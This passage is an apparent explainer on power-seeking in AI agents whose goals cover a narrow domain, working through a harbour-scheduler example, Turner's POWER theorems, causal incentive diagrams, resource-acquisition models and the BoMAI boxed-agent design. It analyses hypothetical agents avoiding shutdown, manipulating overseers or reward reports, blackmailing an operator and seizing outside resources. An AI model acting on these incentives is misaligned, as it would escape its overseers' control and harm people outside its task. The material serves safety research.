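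The count changes because the set of domain-only rewards is not closed under permutation. Rearranging the rewards of individual end states usually gives the same timetable different rewards in different outside states. In the full harbour with 64 states, a domain-only reward with 8 different values, each repeated 8 times, has about 1.8 × 10⁵² rearrangements. Only 40,320 of them are domain-only, the ones that reassign the 8 values among the 8 harbour conditions as whole blocks.

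The 2021 paper allows a claim about "most" goals to be restricted to a chosen collection of reward distributions, but it still counts the whole orbit of each one, including members outside the collection. Turner and Tadepalli later counted only the *orbit inside* the set of allowed parameters (here, reward functions) when that set is not closed under permutation. This orbit contains only the rearrangements that are themselves in the set. For the harbour reward, the orbit inside the domain-only set has 2 members instead of 70.

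Their theorem doesn't need the set of allowed goals to be closed under every permutation. It requires only that, for each allowed goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes, particular rearrangements that favour the larger set are also allowed. Without a delay, no domain-only reward favours staying, so this condition holds trivially and the theorem yields 0 ≥ 0. With the delay, both domain-only rewards favour staying. The rearrangements that would favour expanding are not domain-only, so the condition fails and the theorem implies nothing. It should not apply here, because most of the allowed goals now favour staying.

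### When expansion adds harbour outcomes

The tie depended on the assumption that taking over the grid adds no new options for the harbour. If it instead made two more timetables possible, for example by giving the cranes enough electricity to run at night, the agent could choose from all four timetables by expanding but only the original two by staying.

Leaving costs aside, expanding is now no worse for any harbour goal, because the old timetables remain available. Four timetables with different rewards can be ranked in 24 ways. Expanding is strictly better in the 12 rankings where a new timetable comes first, and makes no difference in the 12 where an old one does. Expanding raises the agent's POWER, measured over harbour goals with independent uniform rewards, from 2/3 to 4/5.

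The ordinary counting argument therefore works again, with timetables in place of states. Rearranging the rewards of the four timetables always gives another domain-only reward, so the set of goals is closed under the relevant permutations. But the tendency is much weaker than for unrestricted goals. For those, with three ways of sharing electricity, expansion would offer 12 end states and staying would offer 2, a ratio of 6 to 1. For harbour goals, expansion is strictly better for half and equally good for the rest.

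Even that result changes if expanding carries a penalty smaller than any difference in reward between two timetables. The 12 tied orderings then favour staying, so the orderings split evenly between staying and expanding. In general, if the harbour has m old outcomes and expansion adds k new ones, a new outcome is best in a fraction k/(m + k) of the orderings. With the small penalty, expansion is therefore best in most orderings only if it adds more outcomes than were available before. A scheduler that can already produce nearly every condition of the harbour will seldom gain that many.

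Expansion might also remove some outcomes while adding others. If running the grid made the morning timetable impossible but allowed the two night timetables, 12 orderings would favour expanding, 6 would favour staying, and 6 would tie. Although more orderings would favour expanding than staying, a harbour goal that values the morning timetable most would favour staying. Tarsney argues that in many possible situations, no notion of power that could be a convergent goal ranks the agent's options. In such situations, knowing that power is convergently useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

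### Rewards that depend on features

A domain-only reward is a special case of a *featurized reward*, which depends on the state only through chosen features. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The harbour goal fits this form with eight features, one for each combination of berths, each equal to 1 if the harbour is in that condition and 0 otherwise. We now permute weights among features instead of rewards among states.

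Real objectives usually have this compact form, because nobody assigns a separate number to each of a trillion states. Most ways of shuffling a sensible objective's rewards among states follow no simple rule. For example, a video game gives points for eating dots, and few people would write a score that rewards one exact arrangement of the screen and penalises an almost identical one.

Narrowing what the reward can depend on weakens the power-seeking result in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. Turner and Tadepalli let the reward be any function of the screen at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so in every orbit, the reward functions that favor leaving the room outnumber those that favor staying by a very large factor. In his dissertation, Turner makes the reward a weighted sum of four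 features, the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds. A majority of reward functions still favor leaving, but the guaranteed ratio is only 3 to 1.

The 3 comes from where the items are. The first room contains a key, and the other items are elsewhere. If the weights make it best to stay with the key, we can swap the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet. The majority remains because three of the four features concern things outside the room. If the reward depended only on whether the player held that first key, leaving would offer the same two results as staying, with and without the key, and the tendency to leave would disappear. This matches the harbour example, with the first room as the domain.

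The tendency can also become stronger when reward depends only on features, as in a small grid example from Turner. The agent starts in the middle and can go left, to a triangle cell or a plain cell, or right, to a circle cell, a star cell or a plain cell. It can stay in any of these cells. If each cell can have any reward, the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left for 1/2 of the members of each orbit. If reward depends only on the shape in the cell, the guarantee rises to 2/3.

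The reason is that both plain cells now have the same reward, so they no longer distinguish left from right. What remains is one shape on the left against two on the right. (When the cells have five different rewards, right is actually best in 3/5 of the arrangements, but 2 doesn't go into 3 a whole number of times, and the theorem counts only whole copies.)

Coarser features can remove the tendency entirely. Suppose one feature is 1 if the agent is dead and another is 1 if it is alive. Swapping their weights turns every goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so equally many goals favour each. With unrestricted rewards in the same environment, the ratio could be 1,000 to 1 or more in favour of survival. The strength of the result depends on how many options the features distinguish among those where the agent lives and those where it dies, not on the number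 of underlying states.

The standard model already includes a similar reduction. A goal could depend on the whole sequence of images a camera records, and there are exponentially more such sequences than final images. Reward functions on states treat many of these sequences alike, and for a patient agent only the long-run states matter. The majority of goals that favor keeping options open is therefore smaller than it would be for arbitrary goals about sequences of observations. This majority can also disappear if goals depend on the agent's own actions.

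### When features preserve the symmetry

If a symmetry among states carries over to features, the theorems apply directly to featurized rewards. Turner's condition for this is that swapping the states and then reading off the features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them. Mathematicians say that swapping and reading off *commute*. In the grid, swapping the triangle cell with the circle cell and then reading the shape gives "circle". Reading "triangle" first and then swapping the two labels also gives "circle".

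The harbour with two timetables meets the condition only trivially. One swap exchanges each timetable under the present grid with the same timetable under the first new way of sharing electricity. The feature is the timetable, which this swap leaves unchanged, so swapping the states commutes with a relabelling of features that changes nothing. The resulting theorem compares the two timetables with themselves. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that, under their definition, a set contains any number of copies of itself through the permutation that does nothing, so even a guarantee of a large ratio can amount to n × 0 = 0.

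Other swaps fail the condition, such as exchanging "morning, present grid" with "morning, first arrangement", and "evening, present grid" with "morning, second arrangement". This swap also copies the two end states for staying into the six for expanding, so it works in the theorem for unrestricted rewards. But it turns an evening timetable into a morning one while leaving another morning timetable as it was, which no consistent relabelling of "morning" and "evening" can do.

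Sometimes no suitable relabelling exists, even in an environment that looks symmetrical. Turner gives an example in which the features are the agent's coordinates, so the reward is one weight times x plus another weight times y. The agent can go left to reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), or right to reach (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two sides are mirror images, but exchanging x and y can't turn negative numbers into positive ones. If both weights are −1, the best point on the left is worth 2 and the best on the right is worth −1, so left is optimal, and exchanging the weights doesn't change this. If both weights are positive, right is optimal for every permutation. Neither direction is favoured in every orbit, so the theorems do not apply.

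Suppose the reward for running a harbour is a single weight times the number of ships loaded each day. Many practical goals for a harbour probably resemble this more than a free choice among timetables. With only one weight there is nothing to permute, so each orbit has one member. If taking over the grid would raise the maximum from two ships a day to three, the agent gains from doing so under any positive weight, provided the extra ships outweigh the costs. It gains nothing if the maximum would stay at two. A port authority will choose a positive weight, so we can find the answer by calculating how the harbour works, without counting other possible goals.

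Turner applies this reasoning to trained agents in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects training to produce an agent that gathers as much of that resource as it can and avoids simply losing. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to get rid of its resources and has no further reason to avoid losing. That second conclusion depends on the game, because an agent that began with a very large stock might have to defeat its opponent first so that nobody could stop it from running the stock down. Turner thinks that designers' methods of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the closure condition to hold in the situations where it matters. That may be true of the full set of objectives that designers could give to any system, but it is less plausible for the objectives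 they could give to a harbour scheduler.

Turner's example from the building game Minecraft comes closest to a goal with a bounded domain. The reward is a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two days of game time. If both weights are zero or negative, Turner finds no real tendency to gain power. If at least one is positive and the training method is good enough, he expects agents that tend to stay alive, since an agent has to survive for a while to fill the chests. This is an informal argument about training, not a theorem. The reward gives the agent no reason to survive past the second day or to care about the distant landscape for its own sake. But ore from a mine 500 blocks away counts fully once it is in a chest near the start, so the limit on where the reward is measured does not keep the agent within 100 blocks.

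## When control outside the domain helps a goal inside it

The distant mine is useful to the Minecraft agent because the agent can get there and ore from it can end up in the chests. If either link were missing, a goal about the chests would give the agent no reason to visit the mine. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this observation into a test for any situation whose causes and effects we can draw as a diagram.

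### A causal test

Their *causal influence diagrams* have a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility (the quantity it maximises, here the reward), and nodes for the other variables. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. In the harbour, arrows could run from the agent's decision to the budget office, from the office to the number of tug crews, and from the crews to the number of ships loaded, which determines the utility.

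An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of obtaining utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and from there to the utility. The budget office lies on such a path. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks, the posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks. The system therefore has an incentive to influence opinions, even though its goal concerns only clicks.

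The precise definition separates the variable's effect from the decision's other effects. Suppose the optimal decision is to call the budget office, which takes up a morning but gets the harbour a second tug crew. We compare the expected utility of calling with what it would be if the agent still lost the morning but the office behaved as though the agent had never called. If the two expected utilities differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control what the office does.

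An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable affects its goal and the agent can influence it. A higher tide would let larger ships in, so the agent would benefit from being able to set the tide. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has *value of control*. But nothing the agent does affects the tide, so it has no incentive to act on it. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), separates value of control from a control incentive because a control incentive should help predict what an agent will do, and so should cover only variables the agent can influence.

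An agent can also affect something outside its domain that has no effect on its goal. Suppose the harbour's cranes dim the lights in the next town whenever they lift a heavy load, but the lights don't affect the loading. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that an agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable that has no path to its utility. The test finds the variables an agent would use as means, so it misses side effects like the dimmed lights, which can do harm even though the agent has no use for them.

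In a causal diagram, a domain-only reward removes every direct arrow from the outside state to the utility. It leaves the arrows from the outside state into the harbour, so a path can still run from the agent's decision to the region, then to the berths, and then to the utility.

If the diagram contains no path, the agent has no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and the real numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. Their theorems cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy in an MDP, so they can apply to a scheduler that works for years. Using the test requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, and diagrams can't easily represent relationships that change. That could matter if an agent can create a new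 path by laying a power cable.

### Paths into the harbour

The most ordinary way control outside the domain can help is by securing inputs. The harbour needs electricity, tug crews, spare parts and money, and the agent needs computing time and information, such as readings from a water gauge further up the river that would warn it of low water a day earlier. An agent that can influence the supply of any of these may have a reason to do so, though often the best way is to order what is needed.

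Control outside the domain can also prevent losses inside it. If an upstream dam releases silt that makes the harbour shallower, the agent benefits from influencing the dam. It would also benefit from stopping hackers who could disable the cranes. If other ports compete for the same ships and pilots, the agent may have a reason to interfere with those ports.

The port authority, whose office is outside the harbour, can switch the agent off. Suppose the agent loads three ships a day and the staff who would replace it load two. A shutdown tonight would mean one fewer ship loaded each day from tomorrow, a total loss of 9 ships at a discount factor of 0.9. If the staff would also load three, the shutdown would not reduce the reward, which depends on how many ships the harbour loads and not on who loads them. A domain-only goal therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if it expects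 its successors to do worse by that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer, or its own objective, to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour or on the objective.

The last path runs through measurement. The agent's reward may depend on a clerk's report of how many ships the harbour loaded. The agent's decision could then affect the report, and so the reward, without affecting any ship. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would eventually learn that its reward depends on, for example, which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could take over the world and secure the highest reward for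 the rest of its existence, that would be its best policy, whatever task its designers had in mind.

Making the task narrower doesn't answer this argument. If the agent maximises the number in the report, its goal is about the report, which may be in an office across town. The designers may think they have confined the reward to the domain when the agent is maximising something outside it. An agent whose goal concerned the ships themselves would have no use for a false report, unless the report affected something else, such as next year's budget.

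### Resources from regions the agent doesn't value

Control outside the domain can provide inputs for a goal inside it, even when the agent is completely indifferent to the place the inputs come from. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this case by dividing the world into regions. Each region's state changes according to only its current state and what the agent does there. The agent has a pool of resources, which can represent energy, matter or technology. At each step it allocates resources to the regions, and the allocation determines which actions it can take in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones.

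When the agent stops, it receives a utility that is the sum of one term per region, each depending only on that region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same for all its states. A harbour goal fits this model easily because only the harbour's term varies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within one region a *cheap lunch* if it produces at least one new resource and each of its actions returns everything the agent put in. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. In their weakest theorem, they prove that if an optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then some optimal strategy produces resources there. The proof only needs extra resources never to hurt, which holds in this model. The theorem only establishes a tie between the two strategies, like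 the harbour agent's indifference to the grid in the first timetable example.

Their main theorem replaces the tie with a strict preference. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking resources from the region in question. Suppose some plan for the other regions is worth more than u but needs extra resources, and a cheap lunch in the region can supply them in time, using only what the plan leaves spare. Then *every* optimal strategy produces resources in that region. Apart from the constant term for the region itself, a strategy that takes nothing from the region is worth at most u, and combining the cheap lunch with the better plan is worth more.

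Another theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. For example, suppose the best harbour result is worth 10 without resources from the grid and 12 with them, and the state of the grid can change the utility by at most 0.5. The gain of 2 is larger than 0.5, so every optimal strategy still takes resources from the grid, despite the agent's small concern for it.

To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with a weight for each region.

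Suppose the harbour is a row of four 0s, and each 1 there is worth one point. A second row of four bits is worth nothing. Using the harbour alone, the agent has to burn two of its 0s to change the other two to 1s, and scores 2. If it burns the four bits in the second row instead, it can change all four 0s in the harbour and scores 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the worthless region, or all but one, if the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as there are bits in one region.

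That condition matters for confined goals because it guarantees that the agent has a use for nearly all the energy. If the harbour starts with three 1s and one 0, the agent burns one bit in the second row to change the 0 and would gain nothing by burning the remaining three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant energy elsewhere is no reason to expect a powerful agent to leave humanity's resources alone, because it could take both. This is persuasive for a goal that can always use more energy, but a harbour with three berths can use only a limited amount. An agent that gets all of that from ordinary suppliers has no use for the rest of the grid.

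The model also leaves out most of the usual drawbacks of taking things. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the grid's operators can't respond to a theft by closing the harbour. A modeller could include such responses in a region's own behaviour, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider the model's treatment of other agents limited. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary purchases, because buying something leaves the agent with less money. Even their example of solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later, fits the formal definition only if building the panels and getting the energy back count as a single step.

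An agent can also get resources from a region without seizing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade as long as trade brings it more than force would. They accept some earlier writers' argument that intelligent systems would cooperate with people for this reason, in the case of a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A harbour scheduler that can buy electricity at the normal price is in that position, and a contract is probably its cheapest way to get what it needs from the grid.

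### When outside control only makes success more likely

Outside control can also help without making any new result possible. Suppose the harbour agent again has to choose between a morning and an evening timetable. Using only permitted means, it gets whichever one it wants with probability 0.95, and otherwise a power cut or a strike leaves the harbour with the other one. If it also controlled the grid and the tug crews, the probability would rise to 0.99. These numbers are invented for illustration.

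Let a be the reward for the preferred timetable and b the reward for the other. The agent's expected reward is 0.95a + 0.05b if it stays within its remit and 0.99a + 0.01b if it expands. The difference is 0.04 × (a − b), so expansion is optimal only if the agent loses less reward than that by expanding. If the preferred timetable is worth 10 points and the other is worth none, the agent should give up at most 0.4 points for outside control.

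Before costs, expansion is better for every goal that one timetable serves better than the other, and makes no difference to a goal that both serve equally well. Expansion is therefore at least as good for every goal, which decision theorists call *dominance*, so we don't need to count goals or decide how likely each one is. Dominance also holds in the technical sense that Turner and colleagues use for visit distributions, because a mixture of the expanded agent's two options, one for each timetable, exactly reproduces the 95 per cent chance.

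The permutation theorems don't cover this example as it stands, because relabelling states can't turn 0.95 into 0.99. But the result here is stronger than theirs, because expansion is optimal for every goal that values the two timetables differently, not just for most of them. Adding a penalty for acting outside the harbour doesn't split the orbit. Swapping the rewards of the two timetables leaves the size of the difference between them unchanged, so expansion is optimal for both members of the orbit or for neither. If acting outside the harbour reduces the reward by 0.1 points, expansion is optimal when the timetables' rewards differ by more than 2.5 points, because the expected gain in the harbour then exceeds the penalty.

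The possible gain shrinks as the permitted means become more reliable. An agent that already succeeds with probability p can gain at most (1 − p) × (a − b) per decision, however much of the world it controls. When p is 0.95, this limit is 5 per cent of a − b, and when p is 0.999, it is 0.1 per cent.

Trying to gain outside control may also fail. Suppose that after a failed attempt the port authority replaces the agent with a scheduler that picks each timetable half the time. If the attempt fails with probability f, the agent gets its preferred timetable with probability 0.99 − 0.49f. Ignoring other costs, we can calculate the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still worthwhile:

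| Reliability with permitted means | Gain from outside control, as a share of a − b | Highest worthwhile chance of failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 2% |

The better an agent does with permitted means, the more it has to lose and the less reason it has to gamble on a takeover. The threshold is the same for every goal that distinguishes the timetables, because the size of a − b cancels out.

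High reliability gives less protection when the agent is patient. If the agent faces the same choice every day, it can make a single sacrifice to gain outside control and benefit from tomorrow onwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a daily gain of 0.04 × (a − b) is worth 0.36 × (a − b) in total. At 0.99 it is worth 3.96 × (a − b), so the agent would sacrifice almost four days' worth of getting its way. If outside control instead requires a daily sacrifice, such as a payment to keep the grid's operators away, the agent weighs that sacrifice against the daily gain, and patience makes no difference.

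Dominance also requires outside control to help with both timetables. If running the grid raised the morning timetable's reliability to 0.99 but lowered the evening timetable's to 0.90, only agents that want the morning timetable would gain, and we would again face Tarsney's problem of options that we can't rank by power.

### Goals that the agent can complete

An agent with a finite target may still have a reason to expand. Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips, which is never quite certain that it has succeeded and can still gain by checking. Under the reliability formula, an agent that is 99.9999 per cent sure can gain at most a millionth of the value of success from further checking. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent loses even less than that by checking.

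Control outside the domain can help an agent that has to *maintain* a result. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style entry, lists a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed among its examples of agents whose best strategies may coincide. Few goals have narrower content, but suppose the button has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming up on any given day. The chance that it stays down for ten years is then only about 2.6 per cent (0.999³⁶⁵⁰). If the agent needs an unbroken ten years, it could gain a great deal by controlling whatever threatens the button. A port authority that asked its scheduler for a year without a missed departure would be setting a similar goal.

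Another way to bound a target is to let the agent accept any result that is good enough. Turner analyses such a *satisficer*, which picks with equal probability among all outcomes whose expected reward reaches a threshold. He shows that the counting argument still applies, however low the threshold, with the same guaranteed ratio of n to 1 when the outcomes that require more power contain n copies of those that don't.

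For a domain-only goal, this has the same effect as breaking ties at random. If only the morning timetable is good enough, the satisficer takes over the grid with probability 3/4, as before, although its goal gives it no reason to. It would leave the grid alone if it instead picked a timetable first and then the least disruptive way to get it.

In the reliability example, how often a satisficer uses outside control depends on its threshold. Suppose the preferred timetable is worth 1 and the other 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the satisficer accepts both the permitted plan, worth 0.95, and the plan that uses outside control, worth 0.99, and picks each half the time. With a threshold of 0.97, it accepts only the second plan, so it always uses outside control. Telling an agent to settle for "good enough" is therefore safe only if permitted means can meet the threshold and the agent has some reason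 to prefer them.

Turner's result is about choosing an outcome at random and then carrying out a plan to reach it. Choosing *actions* at random does not tend to produce power-seeking. Turner points out that a Pac-Man player that moves at random usually dies early, because survival takes a coordinated series of moves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a different problem, which is that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit.

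### Short deadlines

A decision outside the domain has no causal path to the agent's utility if its effects come too late. Suppose the budget office needs 30 days to hire a second tug crew, and the agent's goal covers only the ships loaded in the next 21 days. A call to the office can still affect the harbour, but only after the period the goal covers, so a causal diagram for this goal has no path from the office's decision to the utility. If the goal covered 90 days instead, the new crew would have 60 days to make up for the cost of hiring it.

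A deadline rules out slow ways of acting outside the domain before it rules out fast ones. Hiring staff, building a power line or gaining political influence may take longer than the task lasts. But an agent with only an afternoon could still benefit from switching electricity from a hospital to the cranes or changing the number in a clerk's report, since each takes seconds.

Deadlines can make outside control more valuable by making permitted means less reliable. Given a week, the agent might load an urgent cargo with probability 0.98 using its own tugs. If it has to finish by five o'clock, that probability might fall to 0.60, and commandeering the next port's tugs could restore it to 0.98. Outside control would then add 0.38 of the value of success, compared with at most 0.02 when the agent has a week. A port authority that sets tight deadlines to limit its scheduler's influence could end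 up increasing it.

The period that the goal covers has to end soon, even if the agent itself runs only briefly. An agent that runs for one afternoon but is rewarded for the harbour's traffic over the next ten years has a strong reason to spend that afternoon arranging lasting influence. Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their proposed design by having the agent maximise only the reward of its current episode.

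### Rivals with adjoining domains

Rivals are harder to analyse than power supplies because they adapt to what the agent does. Jacob Stavrianos, introducing a project on power among several agents, recalls that researchers expected most sufficiently advanced agents to fight over resources, but that it was not clear how to formalise this.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used an experiment to study the related question of whether situations that favour one agent tend to be bad for another agent with an unrelated goal. They placed two simulated agents in a maze with 31 cells, with Agent H representing a human and Agent A a powerful AI. They drew many pairs of reward functions at random, with no connection between H's and A's. For each pair, they trained H while A moved at random, then froze H's policy and trained A against it. This order represents an AI that learns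 so much faster than people that people seem to stand still.

They then calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of the two positions and measured the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A negative correlation means that combinations with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. They repeated the experiment with impatient and patient agents, and with and without a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell:

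| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict between impatient agents. Each had less POWER when the other stood next to it and blocked its way, so both did better by keeping their distance. The rule made the conflict between patient agents worse. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was much lower there. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed while varying the discount factor that the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared quite suddenly somewhere above 0.9, though they did not publish the data for this.

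These experiments do not test agents with separate domains, because each agent's rewards depended on the combination of both agents' positions. Whenever A moved, H faced a completely new set of rewards, and vice versa. In the harbour, this would be like giving the scheduler a different goal each time a ship moved in the next port.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could share cells, neither could get in the other's way, so H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's. The correlation between the two would then be exactly zero, because the maze's 31 × 31 = 961 combinations pair every position of one agent with every position of the other. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore come entirely from goals that are partly about the other agent's position.

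The results with the no-sharing rule are closer to a real conflict between neighbours because one agent can physically obstruct the other, but the agents' goals still overlap as before. A cleaner test would keep the rule and reward each agent only for its own cell. H would still lose by being trapped, but it is less clear that A would gain, since trapping H would help A only if H would otherwise have been in its way. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a small handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also note that real-world rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they used.

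Two agents with separate domains can still conflict over something they both need. Suppose two neighbouring harbours, each with its own scheduling agent, share a group of pilots, and each can use three pilots a day. If there are six pilots, neither agent gains by taking one from the other, but if there are only five, each gains by securing a third, even though neither agent's goal concerns the other harbour. A domain-only reward also gives an agent no reason to consider what its neighbour loses. If a third pilot lets it load one more ship but means the other harbour loads four fewer, its reward still goes up by one ship, because only its own ships count.

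## Designs that make outside influence useless to the agent

The agent can gain reward by taking a neighbour's pilots or altering a clerk's report because each changes something outside the harbour that then affects its reward. A domain is *causally closed* for a given period if nothing the agent changes outside it can affect the reward the agent collects in that period. Outside events can still affect a causally closed domain, as when fog drifts into the harbour, and the domain can still affect the outside, as when the cranes dim the next town's lights.

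A designer can try to build an environment where the agent's effects on the outside world physically cannot feed back into its narrow domain. Alternatively, the designer can leave the world as it is and score the agent as if that feedback did not happen.

### A room that ends the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) chose the physical approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a theoretical reinforcement learner that would need far too much computation to run. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into *episodes* of fixed length, and the agent is "myopic" because it maximises only the current episode's total reward.

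The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to seize a power grid for it. The operator can't begin until the door opens, and by then the rewards for that episode are settled. The agent gives no weight to rewards from later episodes, so the grid adds nothing to the total it maximises. Sending the operator out early would reduce that total. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent would forfeit up to 90 points if the operator left after step 10.

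The argument depends on both the sealed room and the agent's myopia. An agent in the room that maximised its reward over many years could gain by sending the operator out to arrange things for later. A myopic agent could also gain from influencing the outside world if it were not confined to the room and the influence raised its reward within the episode.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that intervening in the outside world would not in fact help it achieve its goal. The agent may still seek power inside the room, including influence over the operator's opinion of its answers.

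### What the agent has to believe

An agent can seek outside power that would not help it if its picture of the world is wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore stress that the agent must also *believe* outside intervention is useless. BoMAI has to learn this. It considers a vast collection of *world-models*, programs that predict the next text and reward from what has happened so far. It weights them by how well they fit its experience and plans each episode with the most probable one.

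An agent can't always learn from experience which model of its reward is right. Suppose one model predicts the reward that the operator enters, and another predicts the number stored in a particular computer memory cell. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the stored number after the operator leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with "nice" properties doesn't guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves nicely.

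The solution is to give models like the memory-cell one a lower weight from the start. Each world-model can use only limited memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode, and computes what happened there afterwards, needs memory only for the room while the episode runs. If a model makes this episode's rewards depend on outside events, it has to compute those events before it can output the rewards, which should take more memory.

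Each memory cell a model can use during an episode multiplies the model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that can use three more cells than an otherwise identical one starts with a millionth of the other's weight.

### The theorem and its assumptions

A world-model is *benign* if what it predicts as reward does not causally depend on any outside event that in turn depends on the agent's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious in the formal sense. Cohen and colleagues prove that

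lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the most probable world-model is always benign) = 1

A harsh enough penalty on memory can make it as likely as desired that the agent eventually becomes unambitious and stays that way. A companion theorem shows that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor is a second person who chooses the actions in some episodes so that the agent can learn from them. The agent relies on the mentor less and less over time.

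In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post about the work, Michael Cohen explained why a person does the exploring. The automatic methods he had considered would make the agent dangerously curious, since it would have to try even killing everyone to rule this out as a hidden way to get reward.

The results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The first assumption makes BoMAI intractable, because the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many false alternatives. The theorem about benign models also needs a *space requirements* assumption that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one.

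Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this last assumption in a public leaderboard of game-playing programs. For each game, they took the smallest above-average neural network and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of quantities that describe the game's state. The widest layers had 8 to 20 units for the simplest games and 1,600 for one of the most complex. They don't claim this settles the matter. A closer test would compare an environment with the same environment plus some surroundings, but they had not found such data.

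The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes unambitious. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there.

The theorem concerns what happens after enough episodes, and a critical post, *How BoMAI Might fail*, illustrates what could go wrong before then. It describes an imaginary angel that stops each of the agent's attempts to take over the world just as the episode ends. The agent would eventually learn that such plans bring no reward, so the angel would need to stop only a finite number of attempts. Without an angel, the first attempt might succeed. The theorem alone therefore can't justify switching the agent on, though the objection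 doesn't refute it.

### Harm and usefulness inside the box

An agent with no use for the outside world can still damage it. According to *How BoMAI Might fail*, an idea would probably be the most dangerous thing to leave the room. The agent might find an extremely persuasive argument for doing whatever AI systems want, because the operator would reward it highly for this, and the operator might then spread the argument outside.

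Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail, in which the agent demands high reward and threatens to cause damage in the outside world. They think the danger is limited because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

The researcher Wei Dai objected to an early draft's description of the agent itself as "benign", because such an agent would still manipulate the operator's mind if that raised its reward. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent earns more reward by answering no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end its rewards.

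Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks the operator can judge without leaving the room. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought this would make the design uncompetitive, because it produces "answers that look good to a human" rather than answers that are good. Cohen replied that if the agent is safe, people can keep adjusting the setup until answers that look good resemble answers that are good. For example, they could ask the agent in the next episode for the best case against its previous answer.

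### Scoring that leaves out a path

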